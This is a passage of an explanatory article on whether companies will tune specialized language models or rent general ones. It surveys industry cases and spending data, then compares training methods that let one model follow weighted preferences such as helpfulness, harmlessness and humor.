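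In the company's own test, on analyzing investments from public earnings calls, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps to match what its predecessor achieved in 200. In another demonstration, Inkling 2 Small itself tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast series such as weather and Wikipedia page views, which took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. It abandoned reinforcement learning when that made the forecasts overconfident, and the final model's error was about 15% lower than the untuned version's. If agents can do this reliably, a customer will need fewer engineers to keep a specialist up to date, though the hospital's doctors would still have to check the letters.

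Zhidongxi gives a training price of $1.50 per million tokens for Inkling 2 Small at the shorter of two context lengths. Three passes over a thousand discharge letters of 1,500 tokens each would cost $6.75, far less than the doctors' time. Running the model costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1 per million output tokens. If tuning cut each of the bank's requests from 1,000 tokens to 100, the bank would pay $120 a month, against $315 for GPT-6 Luna with the full prompt. Luna's price per token is lower, so the saving comes entirely from the shorter prompt. That saving of $195 a month wouldn't pay anyone to maintain a model, so at the bank's volume, accuracy would be a better reason to tune.

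### Forecasts of specialization

In April 2025, Gartner predicted that by 2027 organizations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much, by volume, as general-purpose language models. It expected general models to be less accurate on tasks that depend on knowledge of a particular business, and small models to be faster and cheaper.

The forecast is not yet due, and it may be hard to score. Gartner wrote that companies can create specialized models by fine-tuning or by retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval changes no parameters, so Gartner might count a general model connected to the hospital's files as specialized, although it is still one steered model when we count by parameters. Read that broadly, the prediction could come true even if nearly everyone used the same few models.

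In July, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 more than half of the generative AI models enterprises use would be specific to an industry or business function, up from 1% in 2024. By October, Gartner (2025) had moved the date to 2028. The forecast counts models, not usage, so a company that does most of its work with one general model and rarely uses its two specialized ones would already be above half.

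Gartner's spending figures show the current situation more clearly. The table combines its July 2025 estimates with the newer ones in Gartner (2026).

| Worldwide spending | 2025, as estimated in July 2025 | 2025, as estimated in July 2026 | 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized models | $1.15 billion | $1.58 billion | $4.91 billion |
| General models | $13.05 billion | $11.44 billion | $23.36 billion |
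| Specialized share | 8% | 12% | 17% |

Specialized models did better in 2025 than Gartner first estimated, and Gartner expects spending on them to triple in 2026 while spending on general models doubles. General models would still account for $11.9 billion of the increase, and specialized models for $3.3 billion. This fits Gartner's July 2025 expectation that general models would remain the largest area of spending.

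The spending figures are consistent with the forecast about volume. If specialized models had three times the use and about a fifth of the spending, they would cost roughly a fourteenth as much per unit of use, which is within the range that Belcak and colleagues give for serving costs. The figures may also leave out most of what companies spend to run open-weight models on their own machines. But this shows only that the forecast is possible, and supporting it would take evidence other than spending.

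Gartner included domain-specific language models in its top technology trends for 2026 but not in those for 2027, which are listed in Zhidongxi's *Gartner发布2027十大技术趋势* (2026). Gartner makes a new list every year, so the omission does not mean it has withdrawn its earlier forecast. The 2027 list includes large quantitative models, which work with numbers, along with models that reason directly from speech and models that simulate physical surroundings. Gartner expects quantitative models to replace language models in 25% of forecasting and modeling tasks by 2030, according to Tao's *“三道菜”看懂2027* (2026). That would be specialization by type of data, and one quantitative model could still serve many customers.

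Forrester, another research firm, said in September 2026 that the moment for fine-tuned models "has finally arrived", crediting better open-weight models and cheaper tuning tools. Its examples include Thomson Reuters and Harvey in law, the insurer Travelers in underwriting, Optimizely in marketing, and Tech Mahindra, which is tuning models for Hindi and other languages. But it calls the pace of such releases at most enterprises "a relative trickle". It expects the companies with the most distinctive data to gain first, and advises others to compare a tuned model's lifetime cost with that of retrieval. It also suggests tuned models for staff in places with poor connections, and as a backup when a cloud model fails.

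Forrester also cites companies that gave up their own general models as evidence for specialization. Databricks stopped work on its DBRX model because of the cost, and ServiceNow stopped updating its model and turned to supporting other companies' models. ServiceNow's change is as consistent with convergence on a few general models as with specialization. Both cases are better evidence that building a model from scratch is too expensive for most companies than that tuning one is worthwhile.

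## The case for a mixture, and what companies run today

People who expect a lasting mixture think companies will rent general models for varied work and tune their own for jobs that they do in enormous volume or that depend on knowledge or judgment missing from public training data. Their reasoning is mostly about fixed costs. A company has to pay to collect examples, train the model and check it before putting it to use, and it recovers that money only if it has a great many requests or gains a lot on each one. Renting avoids these upfront costs, so they expect companies to rent models for everything else.

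On this view, the hospital might rent a general model for staff questions, which can be about anything, and tune a separate model for discharge letters. Tuning would save the bank less than $300 on its three million messages a month, so the bank should keep renting unless tuning made the sorting more accurate.

Almost any company can seem to confirm the mixed position. A company that tunes one model and rents another has a mixture, whether the tuned model does 1% of the work or 90%. A company that rents five general models from three suppliers also has a mixture in the everyday sense, but it has tuned none of them, so it is better evidence for the first position. Supporters make a real prediction only when they say what share of the work tuned models will do.

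### Where renting falls short

In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) uses the experience of six companies to argue for a mixture. Most of them had tried easier methods before training their own models. Lorica says continued pre-training, which resumes the first stage of training with text from the company's field, changes what a model knows about a whole field more than retrieval or post-training does.

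C3 AI, a business software company, needed that kind of knowledge because its programmers use an in-house "Type System" that does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, a model passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. Agents and tools raised the leading general models to around 60%, but each response then took about two minutes, and the models had to look up how the system worked every time.

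### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and compliance information, launched its first language model on August 24, 2026 (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The model, called Thomson, is for use in CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI assistant for lawyers.

The company had begun with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA tuning. Lorica, who interviewed its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, writes that the models improved at the targeted tasks but got worse at others, as often happens with narrow training.

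Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, the company's technical report, describe what it did instead. They started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it in stages:

- They first changed the model's values, including how it handles political topics. This produced an intermediate model called Snowdon, which came out of a joint laboratory with Imperial College London.
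- They continued pre-training on a mixture of 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text, by Lorica's account.
- They trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.
- They used reinforcement learning to give it practice at legal research with search tools, and rewarded accurate citations.

Throughout training, the company mixed in material that exercised the model's old skills and tested whether it was losing them. It also updated all the weights instead of training a LoRA adapter. Because the company changed the method, the data and the amount of training together, its experience doesn't prove that LoRA itself caused the earlier damage.

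The 200 billion tokens are about 13,000 times as much text as the hospital's 10,000 corrected letters. Even so, Thomson Reuters has used less than 10% of its own content, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

In the company's own tests, training raised Qwen's average score from 73.0 to 78.5. Claude Opus 4.8, the best general model in the comparison, scored 79.5. On legal tasks, training raised Qwen's score from 73.3 to 78.4, about the same as Opus's 78.3. Training therefore brought a weaker model level with a leading rented one in the company's own field, but not clearly past it.

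Some scores also fell. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe coding, which fell from 43.9 to 39.9, as the only domain with mild forgetting, but their results also show factuality falling from 76.2 to 73.7 and robustness from 66.7 to 60.3. Political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3.

In a blind test, legal and other experts compared Thomson's answers with those of five OpenAI and Anthropic models in more than 3,000 conversations. They preferred Thomson's in 53% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the other model. However, Thomson could search Thomson Reuters' licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models could search the open web. Some of Thomson's lead may therefore come from the databases, which a general model could also use if the company allowed it.

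The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) quotes Hron citing that figure as a sign of how much the company's data could add to a good open model. The whole effort cost about $40 million over two years, including staff, experts and computing, so the final run was about 1% of the total. Most of the rest went into research and infrastructure that the company can reuse, so a second model should cost far less than $40 million, but a newcomer is unlikely to build its first for $450,000.

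Few newcomers would have Thomson Reuters' resources, either. Lorica lists more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, several trillion tokens of content and decades of work organizing it. Neither cost figure covers what Thomson Reuters spent building that collection, or what Alibaba spent training Qwen.

Thomson is used first in Tabular Analysis, a part of CoCounsel that reviews up to 10,000 documents against up to 100 questions at once, according to Thomson Reuters. A single job can require a million answers. Lawyers use Tabular Analysis, for example, to go through a target company's contracts before a merger. Thomson is the feature's default model, but administrators can choose another, as SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* reported.

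By October, Thomson was handling about 5% to 10% of the inference in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, Hron told Lorica. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller models did the rest. This is a lopsided mixture, even though few companies have better reasons to train a model or more to train it with. The figure dates from two months after the launch, and the company plans to use Thomson in more products, so the share could well grow.

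### Reddit and other companies

Reddit took an easier route by using Nova Forge, an Amazon service that supplies versions of Amazon's Nova models for further training and manages the machines. Reddit wanted a model that could account for how its communities behave, which matters in moderation because a joke in one forum may be a threat in another. According to Lorica, Reddit says the tuned model misses fewer threats and does work that used to take several models.

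Tuning reduced the number of models at Reddit. If the old models each detected a different kind of violation, they all had to handle slang, context and tone, and building that ability several times was wasteful. Ngo made a similar argument against Drexler's separate services. The argument also appears to hold within a single company's field, where one fairly broad specialist can replace several narrow ones. Reddit has published too little for anyone to judge how much better the new model is, and the company still depends on Amazon for the base model.

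Lorica's other examples divide the work in similar ways.

| Company | Starting model | Work for the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Qwen3.5-397B | Reviewing large sets of legal documents |
| Reddit | Amazon Nova | Moderation |
| Cursor, which makes a code editor | Kimi K2.5 | Programming, offered alongside other companies' models |
| Cisco, which makes network equipment | Llama 3.1 8B | Cybersecurity |
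| C3 AI | Open models, over five generations | Coding and customer support for its own products |

The sixth company, ByteDance, trained its Valley3 model further on e-commerce so that it could search for products using both text and pictures.

Lorica chose companies that had trained models and were willing to talk about it, so we can't tell from the list how many others tried and gave up. All six also sell software or run large online platforms. Thomson Reuters can spread $40 million over every law firm that subscribes to CoCounsel, and Reddit can use one moderation model across its whole site, but the hospital has only its own letters to use a model on. The six cases are therefore good evidence that software suppliers will tune models, but weaker evidence that their customers will.

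### What large companies say

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveys such customers about their AI every year. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), published in January, presents the third survey, which covered senior executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies, all with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

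The sample was not random, because a contractor picked executives from its own database whose companies were already using AI. The results may therefore overstate how advanced large companies are in using it. The answers are also self-reported. In addition, a16z is an investor in OpenAI, which gains when companies rent models instead of tuning open ones. a16z discloses this and says it checked the results against outside data. It also reports that OpenAI was losing share to Anthropic and Google, a finding unfavorable to its own investment.

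Wang and colleagues found that large companies had "trended away from fine tuning models" and toward writing better prompts and routing tasks among several models, but they did not quantify the shift. Their finding matches what OpenAI told its customers four months later, when it closed its tuning service. However, OpenAI's refusal to offer its newest models for tuning may have contributed to the shift.

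In the survey, 81% of the companies were also testing or using at least three families of models, compared with 68% in a survey less than a year earlier. The authors attribute this to the families' different strengths, such as Anthropic's lead in software development and OpenAI's in general chatbots and customer support. This is a mixture of general models, and it is evidence against the prediction that a single supplier will serve everybody.

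a16z adds that startups, by contrast, often use tuned open-source models. The survey covered no startups, so this claim must have another basis, perhaps a16z's experience with the companies it invests in.

Both claims can be true, because large companies buy software from smaller ones. The survey found that large companies were moving from building their own applications to buying ready-made ones for most uses. A law firm that subscribes to CoCounsel may have no one on staff who could tune a model, even though it uses a tuned model to read its contracts. An executive at that firm would truthfully report that it relies on prompts. Tuned models could therefore spread while fewer of the companies that use them do any tuning, and a survey of those companies would not show the spread.

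Budgets support the same conclusion. The companies in the survey spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models and expected to spend $11.6 million in 2026. Thomson Reuters spent an average of $20 million a year developing Thomson. A company could tune a small adapter for far less, but most surveyed companies could not pay for a project like Thomson out of their present budgets.

### Traffic through Vercel's gateway

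Records of actual use avoid some of the problems of a survey. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests from an application to whichever AI model the application's developer has chosen. The gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, and Vercel publishes monthly figures on where they go. The figures through July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and those for August come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

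| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives 13% for April. Vercel sometimes revises earlier months. In October, heise online (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70%.

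The two shares differ because open-weight models are cheaper. Vaughan-Nichols calculates that a closed-model token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight token in August. Vercel values all requests at list prices, so the spending figures ignore any discounts.

Vercel's open-weight share for July counts only four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, serving their own models. A customer who picks DeepSeek through the gateway sends a prompt to DeepSeek's general model and pays by the token, just as with OpenAI, so the share could in principle reach 100% without anybody tuning a model. The count would also leave out Thomson, a tuned open-weight model that its owner runs for its own product. Although a company that wants to tune a model and keep it needs an open-weight one, the table therefore doesn't show that specialized models are winning.

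The growth therefore supports the first position, and Miessler's forecast in particular, more than the second. Databricks, a data and AI company, publishes an index based on its own gateway, and the open-weight models it lists by name are also developers' general releases, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Users can tune an open-weight model later, but the gateway figures can't show how many do.

Most applications that sent at least a million requests in May used 11 or more models, according to *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, a copy of Vercel's monthly report on the Host Hunters forum. Most applications that used a single model were among the least busy.

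Companies appear to divide work among these models by difficulty. Kitson reports that in the first half of September, OpenAI's expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of the company's tokens on the gateway but 71% of the spending. Its small models, Luna and Nano, processed more than twice as many tokens for a ninth of the money.

Small general models already do much of the easy, high-volume work that supporters of a mixture expect tuned models to take over. This complicates their case, because it leaves tuning with the jobs that small general models do badly, which is a narrower range of work than "high volume" implies.

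Customers can also rent a specialized model. In September, the gateway added Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that makes decisions inside software and returns structured answers instead of free text. Almost 13% of paying teams tried it within 24 hours, the fastest start of any model on the gateway, though first-day trials are weak evidence of lasting use. Jev looks suitable for sorting the bank's messages, and because all its customers share it, the bank wouldn't need to own or train a specialized model itself.

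Vercel's customers are not typical of all companies. They build web applications and have chosen a service whose main attraction is that they can switch models by changing one line of code. In June, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), although such models were already processing 29% of all tokens. A fairly small number of heavy users probably accounted for much of the growth.

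### How long a model stays in use

The gateway's customers change models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, models there had a half-life of six weeks and most of the traffic went to models less than two months old. At that pace, a tuned version can be out of date before it is deployed. Thomson took three months to get from the first experiments with its Qwen base to launch, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the gateway ten days later.

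Other companies keep old models longer. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* found that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026, nearly two years after the model's release. Datadog sells software for monitoring applications, so its customers are not selected for their readiness to switch models. Wang and colleagues also found that many companies still used OpenAI's earlier models because they had adopted them early and the models worked well enough.

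The bank might be in the same position. Once its messages go to the right teams, a better model would add little, and a version tuned in January may still be good enough in December. Rapid progress is a stronger reason not to tune a model for hard work, such as legal research, where customers notice each improvement. But Thomson Reuters expects to repeat its training in much less than three months now that it has built the pipeline, and it can start from a newer open model each time, as C3 AI has done.

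### Public derivatives

The second position looks strongest in counts of published models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reported in March that it held more than two million (Hugging Face, 2026). Qwen, the family that Thomson comes from, had more than 113,000 derivatives, which are models or adapters made from another published model. The count rises to over 200,000 if it includes every model whose uploader tagged it "Qwen".

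These totals mix different kinds of file. Some contain only an adapter, while others contain a complete tuned model or several models merged into one. Many are conversions, which store an existing model in another format. Conversion often involves quantization, which rounds each parameter to save memory and can shrink a 16-gigabyte model to about four gigabytes. Rounding changes the parameters slightly but doesn't train the model to do anything new, so a conversion is not a specialized model. Hugging Face's totals don't separate conversions from tuned versions, so 113,000 is too high as a count of tuned Qwen models on the site.

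Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, but a small number of models get most of the downloads. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular, or 0.01% of them, account for 49.6% of all downloads.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. Automated software tests download the same small models repeatedly, which inflates their counts. A company may download a model once and then send it a billion requests. If the company tunes the model after downloading it, the download is still counted under the base model's name, even though the company uses the tuned version.

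Companies also have good reasons not to publish the models they tune. The hospital would keep an adapter trained on patients' letters private, and the studio would not share its villain's adapter with competitors. Thomson Reuters released only the smaller of its two Thomson models, with 35 billion parameters, so Hugging Face's count omits the larger one. The count also omits any models that Tinker's customers have kept private, and the hundreds of thousands that customers trained through OpenAI's service, because those never left OpenAI's machines.

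Running a tuned model may be a greater obstacle than making one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of about 1,400 developers, half of whom used both open and closed models. When asked about the challenges of open models, 18% named difficulty with tuning or customizing, while more named computing costs (27%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment (23%). Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has little reason to exaggerate these problems. Better training tools such as Tinker help with tuning, but developers still have to host and maintain the models they tune.

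There are probably far more tuned models than the public counts show, but their number is a poor measure of how much work they do. An adapter that somebody made and never used again counts the same as Thomson. Hron's 5% to 10% is more informative than either of Hugging Face's totals because it measures work, but it covers only one product at one company. If Cursor and Reddit published the same figure, it might be much higher, since programming and moderation make up more of their AI work than document review does at Thomson Reuters.

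## How one model is trained to follow different preferences

Thomson Reuters and C3 AI tuned models mainly to add knowledge and skill. Other customers only want a shared model to weigh its aims differently. For example, the hospital wants more caution and the bank wants shorter replies. With runtime preference control, the model accepts a stated preference while it runs, so a developer can serve all these customers with one set of parameters. The customers don't have to train anything themselves, but the developer usually has to do some training in advance, and the amount depends on the method.

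### From one average reward to several weighted ones

Developers usually teach preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. The reward model then scores the language model's new answers, and the algorithm subtracts points when the language model departs too far from its earlier behavior. This penalty discourages odd text that happens to score well.

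A single reward model commits everyone to one average preference, as He, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Model for All*. To keep the aims apart, the developer can use a separate reward model for each. A preference vector then gives each aim a weight of zero or more, for a total of one. If the aims are candor, caution and brevity, the hospital might choose (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The weighted reward multiplies each aim's reward R by its weight p and adds up the results:

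weighted reward = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + p_N R_N

Here, N is the number of aims and M is the number of preference vectors, as in He and colleagues' paper. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses the two letters the other way round.

Suppose one draft reply scores 0.8 for candor, 0.4 for caution and 0.9 for brevity, and a second scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. With the hospital's weights, the first draft has a weighted score of 0.57 and the second 0.72. If the bank's weights are 0.3 for candor, 0.2 for caution and 0.5 for brevity, the first draft's weighted score is 0.77 and the second's is 0.48. The bank's model should therefore learn to write replies like the first draft, and the hospital's model should learn to write replies like the second.

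Neither draft is better on every aim. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other available outcome dominates, so any change from an outcome on the front that improves one aim must worsen another. A third draft that scored 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 would be off the front, because the second draft is equally brief and does better on the other two aims.

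### One training run per preference

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each preference vector, using the reward weighted by that vector. If training finds the highest possible reward and every weight is above zero, the model is on the Pareto front, because improving one aim without worsening another would have raised the reward further. Researchers call this method multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF, and use it as a standard for judging methods that need less compute.

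It needs a great many runs, one for each of the 66 combinations of three aims mentioned earlier. (A first weight of 0 leaves 11 ways to divide the rest in steps of 0.1, a first weight of 0.1 leaves 10, and so on down to 1.)

| Method | Training runs for the 66 preferences | How the provider changes the preference |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model per preference | 66 | Switches to another model |
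| One expert per aim | 3 | Averages the experts' parameters in new proportions |
| Preference as an input | 1 | Changes the numbers in the prompt |
| Adapters trained together | 1 | Mixes the adapters in new proportions |
| Reward models that guide word choice | 1 to 3, for the reward models only | Changes how much each aim counts |
| Activation steering | None for the language model | Changes what it adds to the model's internal signals |

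In a test with two aims, Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor for 11 separate training runs on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, 66 runs would take about 612 hours. A provider with five customers could train only the five models they ordered, so the number of runs becomes a serious problem only when there are many customers or they often change their preferences.

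### Which aims conflict

Some aims improve together, so a provider can train one model for both. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tried to predict before training whether helpfulness would improve together with each of seven other aims. They measured the conflict rate, which is the share of cases in which the two aims favor different responses to the same prompt. They also measured the correlation, which shows whether the starting model's more helpful responses also score higher on the second aim.

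They then used MODPO to train models with 7 billion parameters at several weights for each pair. MODPO also needs a separate model for each preference, but it trains on comparisons between answers instead of using reinforcement learning. For verbosity, they trained once toward longer answers and once toward shorter ones.

| Aim paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both aims improved |
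|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | 7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | 20% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| Longer answers | 23% | −0.16 | One |
| Shorter answers | 77% | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following | 16% | 0.88 | None |
| Honesty | 18% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | 19% | 0.81 | None |

The measurements predicted the results well for the first five rows, where people had scored the training data, but not for the last three, where GPT-4 had scored it. The aims in those three rows looked compatible with helpfulness, but every trained model got worse at the second aim.

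Much of that apparent conflict may have come from long, repetitive responses. Some of the models trained on GPT-4's scores wrote responses averaging about 970 words, and over 95% of those responses repeated a four-word phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the responses again with a control on repetition, the scores for both aims rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The same reward model scored both sets, so the responses may have improved, or the reward model may just give repetitive text low scores.

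These results support giving the hospital a control for brevity, which competes with helpfulness, but not one for correctness. If accuracy and helpfulness improve together, the hospital has no reason to make its letters less accurate.

### One expert per aim

Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, trains one expert for each aim, with all the weight on that aim. Three aims take three runs, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). To serve the hospital, the provider merges the experts' parameters:

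merged model = 0.3 × candor expert + 0.6 × caution expert + 0.1 × brevity expert

Each parameter in the merged model is a weighted average of the same parameter in the three experts, so the experts must have the same design and start from the same base model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one expert, but nobody has trained it for the hospital's preference. The method assumes that parameters partway between two experts will produce behavior partway between them.

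Bone Soups, a later version, trains each expert on a mixture of aims, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, and accounts for those mixtures when it merges the experts. Multi-objective decoding keeps the experts separate and combines their predictions for every token, so the provider has to run all three models at once.

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested how close merging comes to direct training, using helpfulness and harmlessness, which was not one of their seven pairs. They trained versions of Alpaca-7B with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For each weight halfway between two neighboring values, they tried merging the two neighboring models and using the nearest one unchanged, and compared both methods with a model trained directly at that weight.

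Excluding the target of 0.5, the merged model's scores differed from the directly trained model's by an average of 1.11 points for helpfulness and 1.18 for harmlessness. For the nearest model, the average differences were 1.06 and 2.32. Across all five targets and both scores, there was no detectable difference from direct training in five of ten comparisons for merging and two of ten for the nearest model.

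The model with the nearest weight can behave quite differently from the one needed, because equal steps in weight don't produce equal steps in behavior. The gaps were largest at a target of 0.1. Merging performs poorly because it only interpolates, without optimizing for the target preference. At a target of 0.9, the merged model was much less helpful than one trained directly.

Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so part of every gap could be ordinary variation between training runs. But they merged close neighbors, while Rewarded Soups merges experts from opposite extremes, so the errors in Rewarded Soups could well be larger.

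### The preference as an input

A developer can instead train one model to follow preferences given in the prompt. In Rewards-in-Context (RiC), the developer scores a collection of answers, adds the scores to the prompts, and tunes the model to produce the matching answers. When the model is in use, software converts a customer's preference into target scores and puts them in the prompt, which requires knowing the range of each reward. The model learns mostly to imitate answers with given scores, which limits how far it can improve on them.

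Multi-Objective Control (MOC), introduced by He and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. For two aims, they trained one model on 11 preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Each round of training has three parts.

**Putting the preference in the prompt**

The software picks one of the vectors and writes it before the user's request, giving a marker for each aim followed by that aim's weight. The model answers, and a separate reward model for each aim scores the answer.

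**Penalizing a miss.** MOC tries to raise the weighted reward, as MORLHF does, but it also applies a penalty when the rewards don't match the weights:

penalty = max(0, mean squared difference between rewards and weights − 0.1)

If the preference is (0.8, 0.2) and the average rewards are 0.5 and 1.1, the squared differences are 0.09 and 0.81. Their mean is 0.45, so the penalty is 0.35. A reward that is too high counts as a miss, as does one that is too low.

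He and colleagues illustrate the need for a penalty with a toy problem. A fisherman has 200 turns to spend on fishing or gathering wood, and each turn succeeds half the time, so any division of the turns brings in about 100 items. If wood has a weight of 0.6 and fish 0.4, gathering only wood earns the highest weighted reward. The same is true when wood's weight is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, because changing the weight changes the best strategy only when it crosses one half. With the penalty, a single model learned to produce mixtures close to the requested proportions.

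MOC tries to raise the weighted reward and lower the penalty, but a change to the parameters that raises the reward may also raise the penalty. For each objective, MOC calculates a gradient, which is the direction of change that improves that objective fastest. It then averages the two gradients, with weights of c and 1 − c, and chooses c to make the average as short as possible. A small enough step along this average improves both objectives, unless the average is zero, in which case no small step can improve both.

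Calculating every gradient in full would be too slow for a large model. MOC instead minimizes an upper bound on the length, using numbers that ordinary training already produces, and then calculates c with a short formula. This takes about as much computation as training on a single reward. However, the guarantee of improving both objectives applies to the exact calculation, and may hold only approximately when MOC uses the upper bound.

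### What MOC assumes about reward scales

The penalty makes sense only if rewards and weights are on the same scale. MOC normalizes each reward by subtracting its running average, dividing by twice its standard deviation and adding one. An average answer then scores 1 on every aim, while the weights across all aims sum to 1. At a preference of (0.5, 0.5), an answer that is average on both aims scores 1 against targets of 0.5, so the penalty alone would push both rewards down, and the weighted reward has to push them back up.

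The rescaling also treats one standard deviation of humor as equal to one of helpfulness, and the averages depend on the answers the model gave during training. A caution weight of 0.6 is therefore a relative setting, and a doctor can't tell from it how many doubtful cases the model will refer.

### MOC against its rivals

He and colleagues compared MOC with three other methods on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using reward models instead of people to score the answers. Their two main measures were hypervolume and Kendall's tau. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that a method's results dominate, measured from a fixed poor result, so it grows when the results are better or more varied. Kendall's tau is 1 if the results always rank in the same order as the requested weights, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

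| Method | Models trained | Hypervolume, humor and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau, same two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1 | 14.2 | 10.2 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| RiC | 1 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 0.78, 0.91 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 1.00, 0.96 |

MOC's hypervolume is twice as large as that of separate training, but the gap is more likely to reflect differences in how well each method was trained and sampled than an advantage of sharing one model. He and colleagues ran MORLHF at only five preferences, compared with 11 for MOC, and each additional result can increase a method's hypervolume. The separate models also followed the order of the weights perfectly. In principle, one shared model can't beat the best possible separate model at any single preference, because separate training could have found the same behavior.

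Removing parts of MOC gives better evidence that its design matters. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method had a hypervolume of 10.9 and a tau of 0.96. Without the penalty, these fell to 6.3 and 0.56. With only the penalty, they fell to 1.9 and 0.02, as one would expect if the penalty alone tends to lower rewards.

MOC also kept the right order in eight tests on weights it had not seen in training, though all those weights lay between ones it had seen. With three aims, as in the hospital's preference, MOC's tau averaged 0.66, which was twice RiC's 0.33 but far from perfect.

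One pair of example answers shows what the reward models measured. A user asked how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model's answer was to approach slowly, throw food to distract the animal or scare it off with a pole. With all the weight on humor, the answer was to wear a really big hat. The first answer may earn a high reward, but it is not obviously safer to follow than the second.

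An outside test was much less favorable to MOC. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, tested their own version on Olmo 3 7B, a newer open model. After training, the model's hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.353 on their scale, slightly below the 0.367 it had before. This was not an exact replication, because they had changed the reinforcement learning algorithm and halved the penalty's threshold to 0.05. Still, MOC's success seems to depend on details of the setup.

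### Choosing which preferences to practice

Lee and colleagues propose a method called MAESTRO. They state the preference in ordinary English, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and add a short description of each aim. They train the model on the weighted reward without MOC's penalty. Their main new idea is to change which preferences the model trains on over time.

Earlier methods fix in advance which preferences the model trains on, but the right choice varies. Lee and colleagues found that training mainly on balanced preferences worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humor and helpfulness it left the model with a very narrow range of behavior. Before each update, MAESTRO tries a small batch of preferences on the current model and shifts later training toward the kinds that earned the lowest weighted reward. For this step, it compares each reward with others in the batch,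 so that an aim with numerically larger rewards doesn't dominate.

After training, Lee and colleagues asked the model which animals the user could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, it also advised the user to check local laws and get a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

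The next table gives their results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, with hypervolumes averaged over five training runs. Panacea, another single-model method, feeds the preference into an adapter's parameters instead of the prompt.

| Method | Training time, A100 hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humor and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 |
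| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 |

Lee and colleagues also found that MAESTRO matched or exceeded MORLHF, which this time used 11 separate models, in less than a tenth of the training time. This comparison is fairer than the one in *One Model for All*, and it supports the claim that one model can replace separate ones when there are two aims. MAESTRO did not clearly beat Bone Soups in hypervolume at summarizing Reddit posts, where the rewards for a good summary and a faithful one were nearly independent, so there was little to trade off.

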